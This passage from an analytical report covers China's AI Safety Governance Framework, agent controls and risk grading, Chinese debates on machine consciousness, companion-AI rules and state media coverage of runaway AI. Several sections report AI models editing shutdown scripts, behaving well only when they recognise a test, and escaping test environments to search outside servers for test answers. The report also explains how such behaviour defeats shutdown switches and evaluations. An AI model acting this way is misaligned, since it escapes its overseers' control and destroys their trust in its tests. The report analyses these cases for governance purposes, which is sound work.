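Version 1.0 offered little protection against an AI system that seeks power. It placed loss of control under ethical risks, and the first measure it listed for that group was to filter training data and check outputs. This might reduce discrimination in a hiring system, but it would hardly stop an AI system from copying itself to another computer.

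The later versions cover an AI system from development to retirement. Version 2.0 calls for a way to roll a model back to an earlier version during development if a new one behaves badly, according to Geopolitechs. Version 3.0 also calls on developers to validate safety during training, according to technology analyst Poe Zhao in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. Testing only the finished product would be too late if a model had already escaped the laboratory.

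Li Yangchun, of the academy that helped to draft version 3.0, described three layers of testing in a state media report, 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) ("What version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework focuses on"). Companies evaluate their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators review some of them and make spot checks. Li added that tests should change as models change. In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, admitted that parts of this system do not yet exist. He said China urgently needed regular professional testing to find contaminated training data and back doors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails.

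The main safeguard for systems in use is a human decision. An appendix to version 2.0 calls for a "human control system" at critical stages, so that people keep the final say. For example, a system might recommend giving a drug or transferring money, but it would have to wait for a person to approve the action. This works well if the person has the time and knowledge to disagree, but an official who approves five hundred recommendations a day will probably stop reading them.

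For extreme situations, version 2.0 proposes "circuit breakers" and "one-click control". TC260 borrowed the first term from electrical engineering, where a circuit breaker cuts the power automatically when the current gets too high. In an AI system, the equivalent would monitor something measurable, such as the number of files an agent deletes in a minute, and stop the agent when it passed a limit. One-click control lets a person halt everything with a single command. An automatic limit is faster but catches only the problems its designers thought of, while a person who is watching can notice others.

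The cases in version 3.0 expose weaknesses in both the one-click command and the three layers of evaluation. A model that can edit its shutdown script can defeat a command that relies on that script. A switch is more reliable when the model cannot reach it, for instance in the separate system that supplies the model's computing power or network access. A deceptive model that behaves well only when it recognizes a test could pass all three layers of evaluation. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour challenges people's ability to interrupt AI and to trust their tests of it.

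Version 3.0 has a separate appendix on agents, which is the longest of its three appendices at about ten pages in Chinese. OhmyNews summarizes the main steps. An organization gives each agent a unique identity, so that others can tell which agent took an action. It grants the agent only the permissions its task needs ("least privilege"). A person approves high-risk operations. When the organization retires the agent, it withdraws the agent's credentials and removes any processes still running.

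OhmyNews compares this to managing staff from hiring to retirement, and concludes that China has redefined agents as members of an organization instead of tools. That conclusion goes too far, because computer administrators have long given ordinary programs their own accounts and limited permissions without considering them members of the organization. The comparison does explain why the retirement step matters, since an agent that keeps its passwords after its work is over could still get into systems, much as a former employee with a key could still get into the building.

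In preparation, the committee had written a separate 90-page report on agents. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the report divides the subject into perception, planning, memory and action, and identifies 11 threats with measures against each. Most of the threats are everyday problems such as leaked data and unauthorized use of tools. A few measures, including limits on autonomy and ways for people to intervene, suggest some concern about loss of human control. This emphasis on everyday problems is probably about right for agents that book travel and process invoices, but it is less suited to agents that help build other AI systems.

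### Grading a government-service agent

How strict the controls should be depends on the grade of the risk. TC260 introduced grading in version 2.0, based on how intelligent the system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and, according to OhmyNews, has five levels of risk, with more detailed rules to follow for each industry.

As a hypothetical example, a Chinese city might want an AI agent to help with its living allowance for poor residents. Under AI Plus, government offices are supposed to use this kind of agent. The city could build a modest version or an ambitious one.

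| Factor | Modest agent | Ambitious agent |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Explains the rules and drafts applications | Decides who qualifies and makes the payments |
| Intelligence | Follows fixed steps and refers hard cases to an official | Plans its own steps, searches several databases and remembers earlier cases |
| Scale | One district with 200,000 residents | A whole city with 10 million |
| Probable grade | Near the bottom of the five levels | Near the top |

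The modest agent can still do harm, because if it misstates the rules, some people who qualify will not apply. But an official sees every application, and the city can correct the error in one district. The ambitious agent is riskier on all three factors. It can cut off the income of people who have no savings, nobody has written down each step it will take, and a single mistake could affect thousands of households before anyone complains.

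Most real proposals would fall between these cases. If the city let the modest agent suspend payments, the use would become much more serious while the scale stayed the same. The published factors do not settle how much the agent's grade should then rise. Sheehan and Singer found the grading scheme in version 2.0 rather general and bureaucratic, and version 2.0 expects each sector's regulators to adapt it. In this case, the civil affairs authorities would have to decide whether the power to cut off a poor family's income is enough by itself to raise the grade, and it probably should be.

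Once it had graded the ambitious agent, the city would apply the controls. The agent would get its own identity and permission to read income records but not medical ones. It could approve a routine renewal, but an official would have to confirm any decision to end an allowance. If a neighbouring office then changed the format of its address records, the agent might conclude that 4,000 recipients had moved away and prepare to cancel their payments. The circuit breaker would stop it because the number is far above the daily limit. An official would look at a few cases, see the mistake, halt the agent and restore the records from before the change.

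This is loss of control in its ordinary sense, and the Framework handles it well. The same three factors would work much less well for a powerful model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory. Such a model would score high on intelligence, but its small number of users and lack of public application would lower its grade. Yet recursive self-improvement would most likely happen in a laboratory, so a grading scheme for products does not obviously fit the danger that TC260 describes in its preface.

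### Guidance, rules and a law that does not exist yet

Wen Yuheng, a law professor, told state television that version 3.0 is not mandatory, but that regulators may follow it as a benchmark, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). He also thought companies could win users' trust by adopting it. Other documents determine whether a company has to do anything about loss of control.

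| Text | Legal status in late 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Framework 3.0 | Voluntary guidance | Self-improvement, deception, escape from tests, agents |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | Government policy, normally without penalties of its own | "Operational loss of control", intervention and recovery |
| Interim Measures for Generative AI Services | Binding on services for the public in mainland China | Training data, algorithms, content, protection of users |
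| National standard on agent safety | In preparation; mandatory once in force | Safety of agents |
| General AI legislation | Under study | Not yet settled |

In their joint agent guidelines, the CAC, the central planning agency and the industry ministry tell developers to become better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. They also say users should know what an agent decides by itself and keep the final decision. The guidelines apply the Framework's idea of human control to products that companies already sell, which makes them more important in practice than any statement about self-awareness.

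The guidelines are also part of the campaign to spread AI. Their stated aims, in the opening lines of the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, are to carry out the State Council's AI Plus opinions and to promote the use and development of agents. The planning agency, one of the three issuers, coordinates AI Plus. The drafters evidently thought that people would more readily adopt agents they could stop, so safety supports adoption here, though the two would conflict if a useful agent turned out to be hard to stop.

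The binding rules on generative AI require companies to take care with training data and its annotation, and let regulators inspect data and algorithms, but they are not aimed at loss of control. Some services need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator before launch. Zhao points out that these duties begin when a company offers a service to the public in mainland China. Regulators can then look back at how the company trained the underlying model. A model kept in the laboratory would not seem to trigger these duties, however capable it is.

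No one has a legal right to watch training as it happens, either. Zhao contrasts this with a proposal by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to give independent evaluators continuing access inside AI laboratories, which is also not law in the United States. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments. This is much weaker than requiring developers to admit inspectors. The newspaper also reports that the standards are written with the expectation that outside researchers will test and audit open models.

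Open models make enforcement harder. In August 2026 Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. TC260 acknowledges in version 3.0 that people can remove or weaken an open model's safety mechanisms and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily audit their safety rules. Both criticisms are fair, but only the first is relevant to a one-click shutdown, since a company that can withdraw a model from its own servers still cannot switch off a copy that someone in another country has downloaded.

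The mandatory standard on agent safety could change the current situation most, because companies would have to comply with it, whereas those that ignore the Framework risk little more than the regulator's displeasure. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, expects the standard to be the first of its kind in the world. Its effect will depend largely on what it covers. It could require every agent to have a shutdown mechanism that works from outside the agent and set a test for that mechanism, or it could cover only identity and data protection, which are easier to check.

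A general AI law is further away. Lawmakers have so far added AI provisions to existing laws, such as the amended Cybersecurity Law, instead of passing a separate act. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry's senior official for AI, told a UN meeting that China was accelerating research into broader legislation. On 3 November the central planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported. This moved the government's stated plans from research towards drafting, but did not commit it to any particular rule on loss of control.

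### Does development still come first?

Sheehan and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, judged in October 2025 that China put development ahead of risk, but they thought the detail in version 2.0 might give substance to what had been mostly symbolic language. They believed the party hoped that technical standards and tests would contain the risks without burdensome new regulation, so that it would not have to choose between safety and growth. They considered the standards and China's tests for the most advanced models immature.

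Version 3.0 addresses some of this. TC260 now describes specific failures that developers can try to reproduce, and its appendix on agents gives companies a procedure to follow. By May 2026, Sheehan thought AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, he described it as a subject that officials had raised without reaching a position. Version 3.0 fits that description, because TC260 raises the question of whether AI might outrun human control but does not say what to do if it might.

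Companies' records are a better test of practice. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) reports Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety evaluation results with any release in the previous year. The other five may have run tests and kept the results private, and the figure mostly reflects the period before version 3.0. But publishing results is one of the easier steps for a developer. Over roughly the same period, monthly output of Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by about 60 per cent, so research was growing faster than disclosure.

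Kendra Schaefer, an analyst at the research firm Trivium, argues on the Trivium China Podcast (*China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*) that Beijing takes the risks seriously and is planning much more regulation, but rejects the premise that China's own progress is the problem. This is compatible with Sheehan and Singer's view, since a government can regulate agents quite strictly and still want more of them.

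Version 3.0 therefore strengthens the case that Chinese regulators take loss of control seriously, but it does not overturn the Carnegie judgement. Nothing in its preface or principles requires a company to delay a model, and innovation is still the first task. The agent standard will give better evidence. If regulators hold back a commercially important product because its maker cannot show that people can reliably stop it, they will have put safety ahead of development in at least one case.

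## Machine consciousness in Chinese rules, ethics and philosophy

In 2024 TC260 listed self-awareness among the traits that could lead future AI to escape human control. But "self-aware" could also describe a machine that can suffer, and Chinese writers often use the same words for both meanings. In all, they conflate at least three ideas.

| Sense | What the machine would have | Why it would matter |
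|---|---|---|
| Felt experience | Sensations or emotions, such as pain | People might owe it moral concern |
| Self-model | A picture of itself and its situation, as distinct from others | It might recognize a test and behave differently |
| Independent will | Aims of its own, which it pursues against instructions | People might lose control of it |

A machine could have one of these without the others. An AI model that recognizes a safety test has some understanding of its own situation, but it may feel nothing. A program that resists shutdown because it has a task to finish may not feel anything either. A newborn baby can feel pain long before it has a clear idea of itself.

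The Chinese computer scientist Lin Zuoquan (2025), in *人工意识* ("Artificial consciousness"), distinguishes awareness, such as noticing that one is thinking, from felt experience, such as the sourness of a lemon. He reports that the public generally believes chatbots are conscious and experts generally do not, but he doesn't identify the surveys behind this claim. The philosopher Jiang (2019), in *A Conceptual Analysis of the Distinction between Artificial Intelligence and Self-Consciousness*, argued that the Chinese debate was really about how to tell AI from self-consciousness, which required a clear distinction between consciousness and intelligence.

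TC260 used "self-awareness" to mean an independent will. Its remedies for loss of control, such as circuit breakers and one-click shutdown, protect people from the machine. If a regulator worried that the machine might have feelings, they would also have to consider whether switching it off could harm it.

### Consciousness as a threat

Zeng Yi defines superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, and in his *People's Daily* interview he explicitly linked consciousness to control. In the excerpts that China Daily published, he argues that people would find such an entity harder to control because they would not understand many of its thoughts and actions. He says it might be "super-altruistic" or "super-malevolent", and that it would be so capable that even a small mismatch between its goals and human values could lead to catastrophe.

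Zeng's argument doesn't depend on the machine being conscious. Chess programs make moves that grandmasters struggle to explain, and nobody concludes that the programs are aware. People are conscious, yet they predict and restrain one another fairly well. Zeng's superintelligence is dangerous because it combines great ability with goals that people did not choose, and a machine without feelings could have both.

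Zeng wants developers to put safety first and build it in from the start, even if guardrails make a model less capable. He thinks repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation can deal with familiar problems such as privacy leaks and disinformation. But he doubts that reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of teaching values to AI, will work on a superintelligence. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that they rate highly. He doesn't explain his doubt in the excerpts, but people would struggle to rate answers they don't understand.

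Zeng's ideal is an AI that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. On this view, self-awareness is part of the solution as well as a danger. If empathy means sharing another's feelings, he is also asking for a machine that feels, and people might then have duties towards it. In the excerpts, he is concerned with people's safety and does not discuss such duties.

Some Chinese engineers made a similar argument in 2021, in the paper in which Logogram found two senses of "consciousness". They named three sources of risk in general AI: models that nobody can explain, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and uncontrollable consciousness. In their scenario, people start with a simple agent that they can control. The agent then designs its own rules of development and improves itself until it is beyond human understanding. Once it is conscious and surpasses people in every ability,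 they can no longer be sure that it will obey, and its good behaviour in early tests is a poor guide to what it will do later.

This account relies mainly on self-improvement, as Zeng's does on great ability. But the engineers also asked whether a conscious AI would be a subject or somebody's property, and they expected legal, ethical and political disagreement over the answer. They questioned why the science-fiction rule that a robot may not harm a human left out animals and "digital minds". Their proposals concern only control, through fixed limits on what a system may do and an outside monitor that can interrupt it.

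Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai have gone further in treating AI as a party to a relationship. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, prepared for a forum at WAIC, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote that people may come to understand superintelligent agents as having first-person experience, self-preservation and autonomous ways of acting. This description combines felt experience with independent will, although evidence for one would not be evidence for the other.

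Their solution is an "intelligent contract" between people and machines. Software would detect ethical conflicts, suspend those it could not settle and refer them to people. It would record the conflicts in a four-valued logic. In the best-known logic of this kind, a statement can be true, false, both or neither, so a system can register a contradiction without acting on it. For example, a care robot might have promised a patient privacy but also have a duty to tell the family about a fall. It would record both obligations as valid and ask a nurse to decide. That would work well for a minor fall, but after a serious one the delay could itself cause harm.

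Yang and colleagues call this a shift from one-way alignment to "co-contracting", though they reserve the final decision for people, and their stated purpose is to protect humanity's position against more powerful machines. The report has no official force, but their expert advisers include scholars from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, so people close to official policy and standards know of these ideas.

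### The Marxist argument

Chinese universities have schools of Marxism, which teach the compulsory political courses. Scholars there commonly argue that a machine can imitate consciousness but cannot have it. Liu Weibing (2025), in *Will Artificial Intelligence Generate Ideology?*, gives one of the fullest versions. He teaches at Fudan's School of Marxism, and a grant from the National Social Science Fund supported his work. His argument has three main premises:

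1. Consciousness is a social product. It arises from practical activity, as people work together to meet their needs, and it separates people from animals.
2. What looks like consciousness in AI is the product of human work. Annotators label the data, engineers design the algorithms, and the finished model combines the labour of them all.
3. AI follows statistical rules. Its output therefore lacks the freedom that makes intuition, sudden insight and inspiration possible.

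He concludes that today's AI shows "conscious" behaviour but has no consciousness. In his account, AI divides mental work among many people, as the factory divided manual work. A writer or painter once produced a whole work alone, but now thousands of people each contribute a small part, and their joint product only appears to come from the machine.

Liu Fangxi (2025), of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, reaches a similar view from the history of tools in *自动社会机械大脑* ("The automatic social mechanical brain"). He treats writing as a "social brain" outside the individual, and the computer as a later one that runs automatically. He concludes that machine intelligence is still human intelligence in a social form. He considers describing it as a non-human force a mistake, which he calls "idealism", the Marxist term for treating ideas as independent of material life.

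Marxist scholars have a doctrinal reason to resist the idea of a machine that fully replaces people. Wang Shuixing (2021), in *人工智能的马克思劳动价值论审思* ("AI and Marx's labour theory of value"), explains that such a machine would contradict Marx's theory that human labour is the only source of economic value, and undermine the foundations of classical Marxism. This helps explain why schools of Marxism favour the argument against such a machine, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

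The argument also shifts attention from the machine to its owner. Liu Weibing expects people to fear rule by machines, but he calls this an illusion that hides the rule of capital. In *人工智能与马克思人的本质的"新确证"* ("AI as a 'new confirmation' of Marx's human essence"), Wang Shuixing (2022) calls the singularity and the end of humanity "counterfactual" risks and writes that AI would instead end capitalist wage labour. Yuan Wei (2021), in *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?*, traces both the benefits and the risks of AI to how a society organizes production.

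This conclusion is convenient for a socialist state that wants AI in every industry, and it is hard to reconcile with the cases TC260 described in 2026, in which models altered their shutdown scripts or broke out of test environments. Ownership may affect how carefully developers test a model, but public ownership does not make the model less able to edit a shutdown script.

Chinese Marxists once made the argument much more harshly. The philosopher Xiong Maosheng directed the writing of *围绕"机器能否思维"的思想斗争* ("The ideological struggle over whether machines can think"), which a Sun Yat-sen University journal published after his death. In a note, the editors called the idea that machines can think "reactionary". They also accused the Soviet leadership of promoting a related theory that machines make the human brain less valuable. Their language suggests that they wrote during China's split with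 the Soviet Union. In July 2026, by contrast, Xi publicly asked how people should get along with machines that begin to think.

### Testing the premises

Whether Liu's first premise is plausible depends on what he means by consciousness. Marx used the word for the kind of thought that separates people from animals. If Liu's use of it also covers felt experience, the premise implies that a dog cannot feel pain, because a dog does not work in Marx's sense. If it covers only reflective thought shaped by society, the premise is more plausible but leaves open whether a machine could suffer.

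To rule out machine consciousness, a Marxist would also have to show that social labour is necessary for any consciousness. Its role in human history can't establish that by itself, just as the fact that animals evolved to fly by flapping their wings didn't mean that aeroplanes had to do the same.

The premise about human work does not show that a machine has no mind of its own, because the same reasoning would show that a child has none either. Liu holds that each person's consciousness is the consciousness of society in individual form, and a child learns language, concepts and values from other people, who worked to create and teach them.

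A Marxist could reply that the child has needs. People work to eat, keep warm and stay alive, but a data centre does not feel hunger when it loses power. This is the best version of the argument, because it explains why practice matters as well as where the ideas came from. It would rule out consciousness in today's chatbots, but might not rule it out in an artificial organism that had to find its own energy and repair its own body. Some Chinese laboratories already want AI to learn through a robot body.

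The premise about statistics is the weakest. Chatbots usually generate words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. This randomness doesn't make them free, but it means that a lack of uncertainty can't be what separates them from people. No one knows whether human insight escapes the ordinary laws of cause and effect, either.

Liu also makes a concession that undercuts his argument. Drawing on a 2021 Chinese survey of the field, he lists five ways to pursue machine consciousness. He says that two of them, symbolic computing and artificial neural networks, can produce only conscious behaviour, but accepts that the other three (networks of living neurons, quantum computing and joining brains to machines) have some chance of producing consciousness. A network of living neurons in a dish does no social labour, so if it could be conscious, social labour would not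 be necessary for consciousness. Liu therefore makes a reasonable case against consciousness in current AI, but he doesn't show that no machine could ever be conscious.

### Philosophers who disagree

Other Chinese philosophers focus more on how a mind works than on its history. Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), in *From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society*, rely on functionalism, the theory that a mental state depends on what it does, not what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever plays the role of pain in a system, so silicon might support it as well as nerve cells do. Wang and Ma argue that AI could in principle be conscious, and use evolutionary theory and game theory to show how people and intelligent machines might live together. A Marxist would object that functionalists ignore the social life from which minds develop. Functionalists can answer that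 social life matters only through the functions it creates.

*Does Generative Artificial Intelligence Have Consciousness?* (2024) applies neuroscience to the question. It argues that consciousness is possible outside humans, and that researchers can look in machines for features associated with consciousness in the brain. Under one neuroscientific theory, which concerns how brain activity is organized in time and space, generative AI is not conscious, though it might become so. The method makes the question easier to study, but its results depend on which theory of the human brain is correct.

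Wei Yidong, a philosopher at Shanxi University, argues in *Artificial Consciousness* (2024) that machine consciousness is possible. He accepts the basic consensus that people are conscious and machines are not, and thinks the hardest problem is how anyone would know if this changed. He also discusses moral status, meaning whether a being's interests count for their own sake. Realists think it depends on what the machine is like inside, while relationalists think it depends on how people and machines relate to each other. If an owner loved a companion robot that felt nothing, the robot might have moral status on the relational view and none on the realist one.

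In *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("Which path for AI development?", 2025), Wei proposes a category of AI between mindless tools and conscious machines. These systems would behave enough like minds to interact well with people and carry out mental tasks. He argues that this would avoid both ethical dilemmas and technical barriers. It would do so only if developers could tell that a system had stayed in this category, which is the problem he identified a year earlier.

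Yang Qingfeng, who led the Fudan report, calls superintelligence a new "other" for humanity, not just a better tool. His article *人工智能连续论反思与存在论探析* ("Reflections on the continuity theory of AI", 2025) describes a series of breaks in which AI changes from a tool into an agent and then into a subject of knowledge. It appeared in *Social Sciences in China*, one of the country's most prestigious academic journals, so this view is well within the limits of what scholars can publish.

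In *人工智能的心智及其限度* ("The mind of AI and its limits"), Qin Zizhong criticizes the philosopher Zhao Tingyang for defining human self-awareness without showing how AI might acquire it or how anyone could check that it had. Qin tries to design a test that examines how a system ranks its values, and whether the value it places on itself fits with the value it places on its goals. This could help detect an independent will, but it would be much less informative about felt experience, because a system could rank its own survival highly and still feel nothing.

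Zhai Zhenming of Sun Yat-sen University also rejects machine consciousness, but without drawing on Marx. His *Why Artificial Intelligence Lacks Consciousness* (2026) argues from felt experience and biology. He uses the thought experiment of Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any, to show that experience is private. He also cites brain damage as evidence that consciousness depends on living neurons, and concludes that AI is an extension of human abilities. The clinical evidence comes only from human patients, so it shows that human consciousness needs a working brain but cannot rule out consciousness in other systems.

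The state funds work on both sides of the debate over machine consciousness. The National Social Science Fund supported Wei's article on how artificial consciousness could become possible and Liu's argument that AI has no consciousness. Marxist scholars have official doctrine on their side, but the authorities do not seem to impose an answer. The *People's Daily* also gave Zeng space to describe a conscious superintelligence, which it would have been unlikely to do if the party had ruled the idea out.

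### Rules for human-like companions

Chinese regulators have so far dealt mainly with machines that seem to have feelings. On 27 December 2025, the CAC published draft measures on human-like interactive services and invited comments until 25 January. The draft covered AI that simulates human personality, thought patterns and communication styles and interacts emotionally with people. Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this in English as AI that communicates and thinks in ways similar to humans. The Chinese draft uses the verb *moni* ("simulate"), so the CAC was not claiming that the software thinks.

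Carnegie considered the draft a significant change because China's early AI rules had focused on political and other online content, while the draft addressed addiction and psychological harm. It was unclear whether the draft applied only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots.

The CAC and four other departments issued the final measures on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The law firm City-Yuwa (2026) provides a full Japanese translation. The final definition requires continuing emotional interaction and excludes customer service, work assistants, and education and research tools if they do not involve it. Most office software therefore falls outside the rules, but a general chatbot that some users treat as a confidant is still a borderline case.

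The measures do not ban AI companions for adults, and they encourage the orderly use of AI companions for child care and for company in old age. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) point out in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* ("Precise regulation of human-like AI services") that the 2017 plan already called for assistants capable of emotional interaction and that AI Plus promotes companion apps. Chen (2026) reports in *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services* that the official aims include healthy development, national security and the protection of citizens' rights.

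Most of the duties concern the effect on users. The main ones are:

| Situation | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Ordinary use | Tell users that they are dealing with AI and not a person |
| More than two hours of continuous use | Remind them of the time, and again every two hours |
| Signs of dependence or addiction | Show a prominent notice that AI produced the content |
| Clear signs of suicide or self-harm | Intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
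| A user asks to leave | Stop promptly and not prolong the conversation |
| A user is under 18 | Provide no virtual partners or relatives |
| A user is under 14 | Get a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service |

Companies may not flatter users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. They also may not set out to replace social contact or control users' psychology. CGAIG's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), a commentary from a research centre at Fudan, also treats emotional dependence as a main risk.

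If a widower talks to a companion app for three hours every evening, the app must remind him of the time after two hours. It can't beg him to stay when he says goodnight. The company must tell him in advance if it plans to close the service, because he may grieve for the character. The rules do not require the company to consider what closure would mean for the character itself, and they do not stop him from abusing it.

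A company must assess the safety of such a service before launching it, and again when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Where no other law sets a penalty, fines for serious violations range from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, and up to 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) if the violation harms someone's life or health. A large company could easily afford these fines and would have more reason to fear an order to suspend the service.

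Dong and Wang want the rules to identify vulnerable users by mental condition as well as age. The special protections now cover only minors and old people, so a depressed 30-year-old would get help in an emergency but no special protection before it. Dong and Wang also want separate duties for the firm that runs a companion app and the firm that supplies its model.

### Responsibility, legal status and welfare

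The companion rules place most duties on the provider. App stores must also check each app's safety assessment and refuse, suspend or remove apps that break the rules. The AI itself has no duties. This fits China's 2021 national ethics norms, under which people bear ultimate responsibility for AI. A company therefore could not escape blame by saying that its companion had decided for itself to manipulate a user. To assign blame, regulators need to know who built the companion, who ran it and what it did, but not whether it is conscious.

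Ethics review follows the same approach and is concerned with harm to people. On 2 April 2026, ten departments issued trial measures that turn general ethical principles into a procedure, according to an overview by Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) of the law firm Han Kun. Some systems that strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health need review by outside experts, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

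The companion measures do not give AI any rights, legal personality or protection for its own sake. This absence is significant because the rules cover the machines that most resemble people, though other official texts, such as court rulings or ethics documents, could still address the subject. Chinese experts discuss legal status, often as a question of who pays for damage. In the Fudan report, Zhang Ping, a law professor at Peking University, calls for solutions to the liability problems of "silicon-based entities" and asks how to divide the blame when several agents cause harm together. A state could make such an entity liable without believing that it feels anything, as it already does with companies.

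In the West, Anthropic, a leading developer, has made AI welfare a practical concern. It announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025. In August it let two of its Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, partly in case the models have interests that abuse could harm. In November it promised to preserve the models it retires. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, the company said it was uncertain whether Claude has moral status.

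Chinese regulators gave users the right to leave a conversation, which protects the user. Anthropic also gave its models a way to leave, to protect the model, which makes sense only if a model might have interests of its own. The two measures are mostly compatible, because Anthropic told Claude not to leave when a user might be in imminent danger. Anthropic's precaution would be unnecessary on Liu's argument, under which today's models have no interests, but a functionalist would have to take it more seriously.

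Chinese and Western philosophers differ less on machine consciousness than Chinese regulators and Anthropic do. Michael Pollan (2026), in *人工智能真的永远不会有意识?* ("Will AI really never be conscious?"), reports that 19 computer scientists and philosophers concluded in 2023 that no existing AI was conscious, but saw no obvious barrier to building one that was. The 2024 Chinese neuroscience paper reached much the same conclusion. In 2024 the US state of Utah barred its public bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person, so Anthropic's caution does not reflect a general Western policy on legal status.

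## Party journals and state media on runaway AI

The Marxist scholar Wang Shuixing called the singularity a "counterfactual" risk in 2022, and in 2025 a Chinese writer on economic strategy still presented it as an American obsession. In November 2026 the party's theory journal printed a warning that an intelligence explosion might threaten human survival. That September, state newspapers had accused American company heads of giving a similar warning to serve their own interests.

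### The singularity as an American quest

In *China's AI Strategy* (2025), the political economist Di Dongsheng compared American AI development to a quest for divine enlightenment. He wrote that Americans hope for the singularity and fear that China will reach it first. In his view, China is following the practical path of AI Plus, building specialized systems that save money and raise efficiency rather than betting on a speculative breakthrough to AGI.

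Di thought the AI boom resembled the dot-com bubble of the late 1990s. He also expected China's open models to win over foreign developers and poorer countries, much as Mao's forces took the countryside before the cities. If he was right about both, a country that spends heavily pursuing the singularity will lose money while its rival gains users.

These reasons to doubt the singularity as an investment don't show that AI will stay under human control, and Di's article is mainly about which country has the better strategy. He wrote under his own name, so the article shows what a prominent academic could argue but doesn't establish any party newspaper's position. Still, his contrast between American speculation and Chinese practicality fits the AI Plus opinions of the same year.

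By mid-2026 the state press was also explaining American talk of very powerful AI as a product of rivalry. On 14 May, Anthropic published a policy paper with two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States keeps a 12-to-24-month lead over China and dominates AI rulemaking. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) criticizes the company for urging Washington to slow China down rather than calling for dialogue. Chinese newspapers repeated the rivalry explanation in September.

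### The July column

In mid-July 2026, AI models broke out of the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for material that would help them pass the test. On 24 July the *Qiushi* website ran a column about the intrusion, Zhong Yan's *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). It opens with the statement that something people had long worried about had finally happened.

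Zhong compares the models to a student who climbs out of the exam hall and searches the drawers in the teacher's office for the answers. To explain why a machine would do this, the columnist uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very capable AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI puts more and more raw material, land and energy into the task, and removes whatever gets in the way, without malice, until the earth is a dead rock piled with paperclips.

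Zhong concludes from the example that even if developers could guarantee that everything an AI says is safe, they could not be sure that what it does is safe. An agent with enough tools can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations in a way its designers never imagined. Developers therefore need to think carefully about the goals they set and the permissions they grant. This explanation is sound, and close to the one TC260 adopted in Framework 3.0 two months later.

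Zhong cites experts who disagree about how likely loss of control is. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told WAIC in 2025 that the chance of AI escaping control completely was 10 to 20 per cent. Elon Musk has warned that AI might surpass human intelligence by 2030 and threaten people's survival. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who expect a takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who are worried, and writes that more and more people see loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

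The column cites no survey to support this, and Hinton's figure is a personal estimate. Zhong quotes no Chinese scientists, although several had given similar warnings. Quoting foreigners may have been a cautious way to raise the subject, or Zhong may have chosen names that readers would recognize.

Zhong criticizes the European Union for regulating AI so strictly that innovation suffers, and the United States for letting the market lead and paying too little attention to safety. Zhong argues that the US approach makes it very likely that AI will get out of control, and presents the Hugging Face intrusion as proof.

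One incident can't prove that. Competition may have made OpenAI careless, but the models escaped during a test for which researchers had deliberately lowered their safety limits. A laboratory in any country might run such a test. A month later a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around a test environment in Britain. China's binding rules on generative AI mostly concern public services, so they probably wouldn't have prevented a similar accident inside a Chinese laboratory.

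Zhong concludes that people must not refuse to develop and use AI, and should speed up its governance while they develop it. Zhong asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently and put the necessary guardrails in place. Zhong also calls for clear limits on what AI agents may decide, and says developers should be able to trace what the agents did.

Besides refusing AI or governing it, a government can make companies wait, as China has done. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that in 2023 Chinese companies delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI. That delay applied to product releases, not research, so it is not a precedent for slowing the development of the most capable models. Zhong does not say what should happen if the guardrails are not ready in time.

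### The American call to slow down

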